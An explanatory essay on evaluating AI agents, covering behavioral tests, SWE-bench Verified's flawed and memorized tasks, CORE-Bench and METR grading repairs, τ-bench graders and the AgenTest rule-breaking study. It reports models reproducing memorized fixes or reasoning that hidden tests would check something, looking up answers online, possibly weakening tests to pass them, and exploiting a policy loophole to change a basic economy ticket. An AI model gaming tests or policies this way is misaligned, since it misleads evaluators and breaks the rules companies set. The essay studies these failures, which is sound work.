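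This seems right, but a missing action can have several causes. If the weather test fails, someone may have edited the system prompt or the description of the search tool, the provider may have updated the model, or the search service may be down. In March, Gunderman still had to investigate to find the timeout, which would not have appeared in a list of skipped tool calls. A developer can also find out why an end-to-end score fell by reading enough transcripts, but Mullen and Gunderman argue that this takes a lot of work. A behavioral test has a much shorter transcript, and the developer knows from the test's name what to look for.

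The tests are useful for diagnosis only if they are fast enough to run after each edit. Mullen and Gunderman's sample command describes a local suite that finishes in under five seconds, which seems optimistic for tests that wait for a live model and a web search. They also call the checks deterministic, which is true of the comparison in the last line of the weather test but not of the agent run that comes before it.

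Because of this variation, they advise against blocking a pull request on a single run. They recommend running the tests in batches and tracking the overall pass rate over time, so that chance failures don't stop developers from changing prompts and models. In March, Gunderman's emphasis was instead on "stabilizing as many tests as possible" and running them in CI by default. The two approaches are compatible if only very stable tests can block a merge, but the results from February suggest that few tests stay that stable, and even a small failure rate per test adds up across a suite.

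A team that tracks the pass rate learns about a regression only after merging it. Gemini CLI merged about 6,000 pull requests in roughly its first year, an average of more than a dozen a day. If the pass rate drops overnight, somebody has to work out which of the day's changes was responsible. As a compromise, Chromium's sample test runs ten times and must pass at least five. That tolerates chance failures, but it takes ten times as many runs, and the threshold is low enough that a behavior whose success rate had fallen from 90% to 50% would still pass 62% of the time.

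Mullen and Gunderman also disagree with Anthropic about when to start evaluating an agent. They see little point in running evaluations before the agent can do routine work on its own code, and until then they would rely on the developers' instincts and daily use. Anthropic recommends writing tests early, while success is still easy to define. The disagreement may come partly from the kind of agent being built. Developers of a coding agent use it all day and notice when it gets worse, but developers of a refund agent rarely have a reason to use it themselves.

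### Behaviors that nobody thought to test

Mullen and Gunderman recommend starting a new suite from a recent mistake, such as an agent declaring a task finished without running the unit tests. The developer then writes a test for that one action. A suite built this way only covers mistakes that someone has noticed, so an agent could answer weather questions from memory without any test checking for it.

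In July 2026 Gemini CLI (2026) released a command that reports how much the tests cover. Such reports can help find neglected features, and tools without a test are easy to count, but nobody has a list of everything an agent might do wrong. An end-to-end test depends less on foresight because it fails when the result is wrong, whatever the cause. The refund test in the opening example would detect an $80 refund even if its author had never imagined that someone would cut the pricing rule from the prompt.

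An old behavioral test that requires a particular tool can also become a nuisance when a newer model finds a better way to do the task. For complex tasks, Mullen and Gunderman therefore advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools and suggest having an LLM judge assess whether the agent solved the problem safely. Their advice bears on the wider dispute over whether to grade an agent's steps or its results.

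They call the two kinds of test "complementary" and do not propose to replace end-to-end evaluation. Behavioral tests give quick feedback during development, while end-to-end tests show whether the whole task succeeds. End-to-end tests also check whether the behaviors a team tests for improve the results. For example, a team may assume that an agent does better work when it asks more clarifying questions. A behavioral test can confirm that the agent asks them, but only end-to-end tests can show whether they help.

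### Rewriting a prompt until the test passes

Mullen and Gunderman suggest that a team with enough behavioral tests can automate prompt writing. A model edits its own system prompt until a failing test passes, and the rest of the suite checks for damage to other behaviors. Trivedy and colleagues warned that every test shapes the agent, and here that happens without a person deciding whether each edit makes sense.

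Suppose the weather test fails and the model adds the line "For the weather in Mountain View, search the web." Every test now passes, but the agent still answers questions about share prices from memory. The prompt has overfitted, meaning that it passes the test without producing the general behavior the test was supposed to represent. If the model instead adds "Always search the web before answering," the weather test also passes, but the agent now searches on every greeting, like the agent Donheiser imagines. The rest of the suite will catch this overly broad rule if somebody has written a greeting test, but it can't catch the overly narrow rule, because that rule breaks nothing that worked before.

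Chance can also make a useless edit look like a repair. If the agent searches in 30% of runs and five successive edits change nothing, testing each edit with one run gives a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, probability of at least one pass. The loop stops at the first pass and keeps that edit. Requiring several passes in a row makes this much less likely but takes more model calls.

Gemini CLI has a related command that has the agent investigate a failing test, fix it, verify the fix and report back. Gunderman merged it on March 2, together with the advice on writing tests. That advice is to prefer a few realistic tests over many small ones, which should help because a single sentence added to the prompt is less likely to satisfy a realistic test by accident. An agent told to make a test pass might also weaken the test, so reviewers should read changes to the test as carefully as changes to the prompt.

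A more direct protection is to keep some prompts out of the loop. For the weather test, these could include questions about a share price, a train time and last night's football score, along with a greeting and a sum that need no search. The model never sees them while it edits, and the team runs them once on the finished prompt. If the weather test passes and the share-price question fails, the edit was too narrow. If the team keeps sending the model back until these prompts pass too, the finished prompt will have been fitted to them as well, and the team will need new ones.

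## SWE-bench Verified and the limits of real-task benchmarks

It is hard to keep a public benchmark's tests out of a model's training data, even if the agent can't see them during a run. SWE-bench's tasks come from open-source projects whose bug reports, fixes and tests anyone can read, including the companies that train models. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, still became the standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models had learned some of the answers.

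### How a bug report becomes a task

For each task, the agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it was just before the pull request that fixed that issue, and edits the code to solve the problem. A script then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code, check whether the agent solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass on the old code, check whether the agent broke something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

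OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which converts text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`.

| Part of the task | In this example | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | SymPy just before the fix | Agent |
| Issue text | The input that crashes `kernS`, and the error: `kern` "referenced before assignment" | Agent |
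| Fail-to-pass test | `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)` | Grader |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Tests of SymPy's other functions, which already worked | Grader |

The agent has to find the function, work out why the variable `kern` can lack a value, and fix the code without breaking the rest. A patch that only suppresses the error will fail, because the test compares the returned expression with the correct one. *SWE-bench* reports that the average codebase the agent has to search has 438,000 lines, while the average issue is 195 words long and the human fix changes about 33 lines.

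Many of the original tasks were less fair than this one. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact wording that the developers later agreed on while discussing the fix. An agent that made the setting work would fail the test.

To remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI and the benchmark's developers had 93 programmers review 1,699 of its 2,294 tasks. Three people rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to discard it. Reviewers objected that the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the reviewed tasks, and that the issue text was too vague in 38.3%. In all, 68.3% of the reviewed tasks were discarded, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the rest.

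The remaining tasks were mostly short. The reviewers estimated that an experienced programmer could fix 196 of the 500 in under 15 minutes and would need more than an hour for only 45. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) call the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents but say it is limited to simple bug fixes in familiar repositories.

### From 2% to 81%

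Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the full benchmark. It wrote each patch in a single call, using files picked by a keyword search, rather than working as an agent. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full benchmark. GPT-4o, with the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried, scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, which leaves out the bad tasks. Verified also has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores rose within each difficulty level too, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

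The record on Verified reached 74.9% about a year later and 80.9% by February 2026. The last six points took six months, which was slow for this benchmark, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

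In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, a task from the code checker pylint has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run. In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not requested in the issue. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate bugs, and the task's tests cover all three, but its description includes only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

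The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of Verified. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The true ceiling is uncertain because OpenAI audited only tasks chosen for being hard and left the other 362 unchecked. An audit of failures was also unlikely to find tests so weak that a wrong patch passes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark independently, includes an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, but the group now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

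A model that has memorized the answer can solve some of the nearly impossible tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly request. In its reasoning, the model recalled a parameter of that name from around Django 4.1 and decided to add it because hidden tests would check the new behavior.

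OpenAI then tested for memorization directly. For each Verified task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit details from another model that the model could have produced only from training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced a human fix or specific details from at least some tasks.

Gemini's example involves the Django issue *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Grosse reported there that the pattern for valid usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also allows a line break at the end. Grosse suggested putting `\A` at the start of the pattern and `\Z` at the end. The developers found that the start was already safe and changed only the end. Given only the task's ID, Gemini reproduced the developers' fix, including its line numbers. But when it recited the issue text, it replaced Grosse's suggested pattern with the developers' pattern. Its recall of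 the issue was inexact, but it included the fix an agent needs to pass the task.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5 had access to the fixes when it wrote the questions, so it could have given the answers away, but OpenAI had a second model check for leaks and then reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. The 2023 SWE-bench paper looked for memorization by comparing results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved fewer than one task in 20, which left little room for a difference to appear.

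### The benchmarks that followed

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249.

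These figures also imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the lower count of broken tasks, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the higher count. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass, but that was the main fault in only 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Unless the reviewers were too harsh, the model passed the other broken tasks by guessing a hidden requirement, remembering it or looking it up. Looking it up seems to be common. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% without access to the repository's later history and the open internet. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks the network when it runs Verified, to prevent models from looking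 up answers.

No single benchmark has replaced Verified. In June 2026 the coding-agent company Cognition released FrontierCode, a set of tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a patch must be good enough to merge by the standards maintainers set for their own projects, and even the strongest models struggle to meet them. Scores on other new benchmarks are also low. For example, SWE-bench CLI requires changes across several files, and the top two scores listed by Snorkel AI, an AI data and benchmark company, are 16.6% for Opus 5.5 and 16.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

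The low scores partly reflect stricter grading. SlopCodeBench measures how code quality declines as an agent keeps adding to a program. According to Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the same code from GPT-6 Astra solves 16.3% of the steps by the strictest measure and 69.4% when only core functions count.

### CORE-Bench: correct answers marked wrong

The grader that rejected 96.12 for having too few decimals was part of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025 the benchmark's team at Princeton reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looked into the result, and within days the score was 95%. The team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), distinguishes two causes of the increase.

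The harness had the larger effect. The team had run every model in its own harness, CORE-Agent, to compare them on equal terms. When Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, its score rose from 42% to 78% under the original grading. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows that the better run also cost about half as much. The team isn't sure why the harness mattered so much. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models had begun to hurt performance. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so using the same harness for every model had not made the comparison fair.

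Corrections to the grading added the other 17 points. To allow for small variations, the team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical range calculated from those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to a single value, and even a rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks had vague instructions that allowed several valid answers. After checking Opus 4.5's work by hand, the team accepted its answers in eight tasks and removed a ninth task because the paper's data were no longer online.

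Nobody had noticed these faults while the best agents scored around 20%, because an agent that can't run the paper's code fails before a rounding error can affect the result. The faults mattered only once most of the remaining failures were close to correct. A team with its own suite can expect the same pattern, and should read the transcripts of failed tasks more carefully as the pass rate rises.

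### METR: instructions that contradicted the grading

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a different kind of faulty task in its time-horizon suite. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's guide, the instructions for some of METR's tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. An agent that followed the instructions and stopped at the target failed, while one that ignored the target and kept optimizing could pass.

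METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a broader repair of the suite. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an agent could get a high score without doing the work. It also added 73 tasks. After these changes, the estimated time horizon rose 55% for GPT-5 and fell 57% for one GPT-4 version. Random variation and the new tasks contributed to these shifts, and most of the new estimates were within the old, very wide margins of error.

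Checking for such faults takes longer than running the tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, about 1,000 runs should in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. That time includes fixing tasks, restarting runs, and manually reviewing suspicious successes.

### More memory, higher score

Even a sound task can give different results on different machines. An agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with a fixed share of a machine's memory and processing power, where it may install software, start other programs and run large test suites. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest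 ones.

Under the strictest limits, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task, and infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail. Tripling the limits reduced this to 2.1% but did not raise the success rate by more than chance could explain, because most of the agents that had been running out of memory would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost four, because the additional memory made new approaches possible. For example, in a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some LLMs begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code, but LLMs that do the mathematics with Python's standard library can still succeed.

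The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Chance alone can change a score by more than that. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was used. Anthropic could detect the 1.54-point difference because it ran each of 227 problems ten times at each memory setting.

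Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead of less than three points unless the test setups are known to match. The same caution applies when a team compares this week's agent with last week's, because the agent may seem to have improved if the CI provider has moved the job to a larger machine.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this happens. METR paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the test runner pytest to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated grader. The patches covered 95 Verified tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing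 who or what had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and would have merged only 68% of them, although all had been merged in reality. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, a model's score from the maintainers was 24 percentage points below its score from the tests. The adjustment is imprecise because, with only 47 human fixes reviewed, the true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

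Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Some broke other code or did not solve the reported problem, even though they had passed tests designed to detect those failures. METR therefore found tests that accept wrong patches, in addition to the tests OpenAI's audit found that reject correct ones.

METR found few of the faults that OpenAI had reported. In a side check of 27 issues on which agents had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch for only one. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model could not reliably solve, where faulty tests are most likely, and looked for tests that could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether the tests had rejected correct patches, and most patches that fail the tests are wrong.

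METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, and better prompting might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. But the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers matters for anyone who reads a benchmark score as an amount of finished work. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

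### What a single call cannot test

Despite these faults, a whole task tests abilities that a single model call can't. To repair `kernS`, an agent has to plan where to look, use tools to search and edit the code, and recover if its first idea fails, with each step depending on the results of the previous one.

The 2023 results came from models without this loop. In almost half of the tasks, a keyword search that could supply up to 27,000 tokens of code missed every file that needed changing, and the model could not search again. More than half of Claude 2's patches could not be applied to the code, whereas an agent would have seen an error message and could have tried again. Giving Claude 2 the correct files raised its score only to 4.8%, so finding them was just part of the difficulty. By August 2024, GPT-4's score on an easier subset, SWE-bench Lite, ranged from 2.7% in an early harness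 that retrieved files for the model to 28.3% in the best one. Testing individual model calls would have missed most of that difference, and also the 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench from a change of harness.

Whole-task benchmarks are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for estimating how much real work either can do. If both versions run on the same tasks and machines with the same grader, a broken task usually hurts both equally. A team still needs enough trials to rule out chance, which makes full benchmarks expensive. Some teams build benchmarks for their own product because their users may want very different work from the bug fixes in Verified. Comparing versions is less effective at removing the effect of memorized answers. A model that remembers the Django fix can write it without searching the code, so a change that breaks the agent's search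 tool may leave its score on that task unchanged.

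## Customer-service agents and the choice between checking results and checking steps

Coding benchmarks can mostly ignore how an agent worked, because the repository's tests check the code it leaves behind. The steps matter more in customer service. If an agent sends $56 to the right card without verifying who asked for it, the company has a security problem even though its accounts are correct. Test writers disagree about how much a grader should check the steps as well as the result, and much of their evidence comes from one family of benchmarks.

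### A customer played by a model

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. One model plays the customer and another runs the agent under test. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The model playing the customer has a private instruction describing the customer's identity and goal, and it is not shown the agent's tool calls.

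In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Davis is instructed to ask how much each option would save and take the larger amount, so the correct result is a single return, with $54.04 refunded to a credit card. When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with a copy in which only that return has happened. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts Davis asked about. The agent passes if both checks succeed, regardless of what else it looked up or said.

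This grading works only if exactly one final database is correct. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those the agent rarely or never solved. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Princeton also offers a cleaned version of the benchmark.

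The simulated customer makes mistakes too. For *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had annotators read conversations from each domain. The annotators found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. Most were harmless, but errors made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted its instructions.

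τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the customer has tools as well. The agent cannot turn off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to ask, and the simulated customer then changes the setting on a simulated phone. What the customer can report depends on the state of that phone, and fatal errors by the customer fell to 6% of conversations. The grader checks only whether certain conditions hold at the end, such as the phone having service. Talking to a customer turned out to be a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it operated the phone itself.

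| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 61% | 35% | not yet included |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 89% | 70% | 98% |

These are average success rates for one trial. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was far lower, at about 25%. The rows are only roughly comparable because a different model played the customer each time and Anthropic added advice about known failures to Opus 4.5's prompt.

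With telecom nearly solved, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) added a banking domain, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The grader still checks the database. GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, solved about 25% of the tasks, and even an agent given exactly the documents it needed could solve only about 40%. On the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3%, less than a point ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

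### One refund, three graders

In the earlier example, the refund agent handles order 4417, a torn jacket listed at $80 but bought on sale for $56. Under the shop's policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity, state the amount, get a clear yes, and refund the price paid, either to the card or as store credit.

Three graders score the conversation. The first compares the final database with a copy that contains one refund of $56 to the card and a closed ticket. The second requires calls to `verify_identity`, `fetch_policy`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`, and forbids `cancel_order` because the jacket has already been delivered. It also rejects refunds above $100, a limit taken from a sample test in Anthropic's guide. The third is an LLM that judges whether the agent's messages are clear and considerate.

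| Grader | A bad run that passes | A good run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Final database | The agent refunds $56 without checking who is asking, and the person happens to be the customer | The customer prefers store credit, which the policy allows, but the expected database has a card refund |
| Tool calls | The agent makes all four required calls but refunds $80 | The agent skips `fetch_policy` because the order record already contains the return terms |
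| LLM judge | The refund tool returns an error, and the agent kindly and clearly announces a $56 refund that does not exist | The customer asks for a short answer, and the judge marks "Done, $56 back to your card" as cold |

A developer can repair each of these graders, but only after noticing the problem. The developer can specify the card in the simulated customer's instruction, as τ-bench does, set the amount to exactly $56, and give the judge the tool results.

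Requiring a run to pass all three graders would reject every bad run in the table, but it would also reject every good one, because at least one grader wrongly fails each of them. A bad run that isn't in the table could still pass. If the agent issues the refund first and verifies the customer's identity afterwards, the database is correct, the transcript contains all the required calls, and the messages can be polite.

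### The basic economy ticket

Anthropic's guide advises against checking that an agent made a series of tool calls in a set order. It argues that such tests are brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not anticipate, so it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". The agent that skipped `fetch_policy` is a small example of this.

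The guide also gives a better-known example of an unexpected solution, from τ²-bench's airline domain. A distressed customer wants to move a flight by two days but has a basic economy ticket, which the airline does not allow anyone to change. The expected answer is a refusal. However, the policy lets every passenger change cabin, and tickets in higher cabins can be changed, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then moved the flight. The benchmark scored the run as a failure.

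Anthropic has described this behavior in conflicting ways. The guide calls it a better solution for the user, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it "insightful (and legitimate)". The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, describes it as a way to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. The card also reports that stating this intent in the policy stopped the behavior.

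The example is weak support for grading results over steps, because a check on the result failed the run. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline run passes if the final database is right and the agent has told the customer everything required. This run failed because the expected database had the original flight and the agent had changed it. A simple check on steps might have passed the run. For example, a rule against calling the flight-change tool on a basic economy ticket would not have caught the change, because the ticket was no longer basic economy when the agent made the call.

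The example shows that a database comparison includes a judgment about what the policy means. The system card lists a second loophole, in which the agent cancels a basic economy ticket and books a new one. The 2024 τ-bench paper gives an example in which canceling and rebooking a basic economy ticket is the correct solution. The two cases may differ in detail, since the policy also restricts cancellations, but a test author has to decide such cases one by one.

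These decisions can change a comparison between models. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, including the ones with loopholes, and submitted the changes to the benchmark's developers. With the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%, so the gap between them grew from almost nothing to about 10 percentage points.

### Broken rules behind a correct database

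*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for checking steps. It tested τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom agents on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, without planting any bugs. It used a model to extract rules from each agent's system prompt and tool definitions, and to add unwritten rules that a business would expect. This produced 551 rules, each with a condition, a request and a behavior to check. Human reviewers judged 88% of them correct.

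The program then tried to make the agents break the rules. For each rule, it prepared a database in which the condition held, and a simulated customer made the request. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks the airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The agent's instructions don't require the person asking to own the reservation.

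When customers were cooperative, the DeepSeek agents broke only six rules in 504 runs, one for each rule that the program could test. In two further rounds, the customers used tactics such as agreeing to a change before the agent had listed its details, or supplying a value that the agent should have looked up. By the end, the DeepSeek agents had broken 89 rules and the Qwen agents 121. Two authors reviewed every run.

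Among runs with a bug, checking only the final database would have missed it in 60% of the DeepSeek runs and 59% of the Qwen runs. The database was unchanged in 42% and 37% of the runs with a bug, respectively. In the rest of the missed cases, it had changed to a state that a correct run could also have produced, for example because the agent made a permitted change without waiting for the customer to agree.

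These percentages are shares of runs, not of distinct bugs, and they probably overstate what a τ-bench grader would miss. Quan and colleagues treat a change to another customer's reservation as undetectable from the database, since Bob could have asked for the bag himself. But in a test written for Alice's conversation, the expected database has no extra bag, so the grader would fail the run. Most of the runs also involved customers who were trying to cause mistakes, and the share could be quite different in ordinary conversations.

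Still, someone has to think of Alice's case before writing that test. The 278 handwritten tasks in τ²-bench exposed only five broken rules with DeepSeek and eight with Qwen, and the DeepSeek agents passed about 90% of the tasks.

In the original τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, and its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The policy requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes an order. Without this rule, the agent presumably skips the confirmation more often, but the database comparison cannot detect that, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. In the airline domain, where the rules are harder to guess, the score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

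*AgenTest* also contains evidence for Anthropic's side. Quan and colleagues compared their program with MANTRA, a set of tests that applies fixed checks to the sequence of tool calls. MANTRA reported 281 violations by the DeepSeek agents, of which the reviewers confirmed 16. The comparison puts MANTRA at a disadvantage because MANTRA sends the agent a single message, with no customer to answer questions, so the reviewers did not count missing confirmations as bugs. But a developer who had to investigate 281 reports to find 16 bugs would probably stop reading the reports.

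Even a written rule may not be worth testing. All three system prompts forbid the agent to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. The DeepSeek agents broke this rule in 69.3% of the runs with cooperative customers. Quan and colleagues left it out of their counts because it would have added the same violation to every method they compared. A gate that enforced it would have blocked most runs over something a customer might never notice.

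### Checking only the order that matters

A team can check the few steps whose order matters and leave the rest to the agent. For example, every successful refund by the refund agent must come after a successful identity check on the order's owner. Code can test this by finding each refund in the transcript and searching backwards for the identity check.

| Tool calls, in order | Order check |
|---|---|
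| `verify_identity`, `fetch_policy`, `process_refund` | Pass |
| `get_order`, `verify_identity`, `process_refund` | Pass: the agent may look up the order first and skip the policy |
| `fetch_policy`, `process_refund`, `verify_identity`, `send_confirmation` | Fail: the identity check came too late |
| `verify_identity` (no match), `process_refund` | Fail: the identity check did not succeed |
| `verify_identity`, `transfer_to_human` | Pass: the agent made no refund |

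All three graders missed the third run. The last run shows why checking the order of steps cannot replace checking the result, since an agent that never issues a refund always satisfies the order constraint. The database comparison determines whether the customer should have received the money.

Other constraints need a judge. Code can find the refund call, but whether "fine, whatever" meant the customer agreed to $56 depends on what the agent had just said. In AgenTest's runs with cooperative customers, code did 85% of the checks and a model judged the rest. The model had to support each verdict with quotations, which the program then looked for in the transcript.

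Choosing the constraints is harder. AgenTest's program looks for tools that need another tool's output and requires that the other tool be called first, unless the customer could supply the same information. For example, an agent need not look up a reservation before canceling it if the customer can read out the number. For rules that come from a policy, a reasonable test is whether the company would object to a run that broke the rule but ended with the right result. It would object to a refund without an identity check, but probably not to one without a policy lookup.

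Order constraints would catch only a minority of the bugs reported in *AgenTest*. Acting before a required confirmation or check accounted for 12 of the 89 broken rules on DeepSeek and 25 of the 121 on Qwen. The most common problem was an invalid value in a tool call, such as one in the wrong format or one that nobody had supplied, which accounted for 43 on DeepSeek and 46 on Qwen. Code can check these values too, regardless of the order of the calls.

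Tools can enforce some rules better than tests can. If `process_refund` returns an error until the identity check has succeeded, the agent cannot issue a refund before then, and an ordinary unit test can confirm that the tool returns the error. τ-bench's tools already reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Quan and colleagues recommend that tools enforce rules about ownership, values and the order of calls. However, rules about the conversation, such as getting a clear yes from the customer, still depend on the model.

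Testing one rule at a time can also miss broken rules. MANTRA, τ²-bench's own tasks and a third method together found 26 broken rules on DeepSeek, and AgenTest missed 20 of them. Most appeared in long conversations with several requests, such as booking a flight and then asking for compensation. A team that already runs whole conversations as end-to-end tests can also apply its order checks to those transcripts, with a few lines of code and no further model calls.

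## Visual Studio Code and benchmarks run on request

A finished transcript only shows what the agent did before the latest change to its harness, so a team has to run the changed harness to find out whether it still works. One quick way is to save the model's replies and feed them to the new code. Microsoft has tested the AI assistant in its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), this way. It also has a much slower benchmark that runs on a proposed change on request.

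Outsiders could first read the fast tests on June 30, 2025, when Microsoft released the code of GitHub Copilot Chat, the part of the editor that contains the agent. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) invited readers to study how the team writes its prompts and what it sends to the model. Willison went through the code the same day and wrote in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat* that its "neatest trick" was a cache of model replies kept in a small SQLite database.

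### Replies from a cache

The project's guide, *Contributing to GitHub Copilot Chat*, describes three groups of tests. Unit tests run outside the editor, integration tests run inside it, and simulation tests call a model. Each simulation test runs ten times because the model's replies vary. A baseline file in the repository holds the results of every test, and the cache is stored beside it.

Suppose a simulation test asks the assistant to rename a function, and a developer has changed only the code that applies edits to files. The test then runs like this:

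1. The harness builds the prompt from the system prompt, the user's request, the file and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The test looks up that prompt in the cache and finds the reply that a model gave when somebody recorded it.
3. The harness treats the reply as new. It parses the edit and applies it to the file.
4. If the agent needs another round, the next prompt includes the result of the edit, and the test looks up that prompt too.
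5. The test checks the finished file and compares the score over ten runs with the baseline.

No model takes part, so the run is quick, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time.

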